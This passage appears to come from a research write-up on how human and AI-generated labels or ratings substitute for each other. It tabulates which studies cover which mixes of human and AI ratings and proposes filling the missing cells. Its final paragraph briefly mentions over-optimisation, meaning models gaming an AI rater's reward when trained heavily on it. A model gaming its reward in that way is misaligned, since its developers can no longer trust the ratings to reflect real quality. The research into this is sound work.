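An estimate that hardly changes with σ is useful for forecasting research output, but not for measuring σ. The share of time spent coding works better, because it ranges from 17% to 83% depending on σ. Kwa argues from this share that σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend implausibly little time coding. For ratings, the most useful measurements are likewise of results that vary greatly with σ, such as quality with plenty of AI ratings and almost no human ones.

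### What existing studies cover

Existing studies fill several parts of the grid, though not with the same task, model or yardstick:

| Part of the grid | Labels or ratings | Written examples or demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| All human against all AI | Lee and colleagues; Hakimi and colleagues | Ashok and May |
| Many human and many AI | Lee and colleagues; Driss and colleagues | *MolmoWeb* |
| Few human and many AI | Xia and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Ashok and May |
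| Fixed total, changing human share | Miranda | Ashok and May |
| Fixed budget, changing mix | Mallen and Belrose | Empty |
| H fixed at two levels, M rising | Empty | Ashok and May |
| M high, H falling towards zero | *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, in part | Ashok and May, in part |
| Every H with every M, judged by a separate expert panel | Empty | Empty |

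Mallen and Belrose come closest to a full grid. Plotting their results by the number of labels instead of by cost would already give rough isoquants, though only for raters who never make mistakes.

For real human and AI raters, the most useful missing cells combine a current AI rater with between zero and a few hundred human ratings. They are also among the cheapest to fill because they need few human ratings for training, and most of the cost would be the expert panel. The developer should train the models in those cells as much as it would train a product, because light training may not expose over-optimisation.
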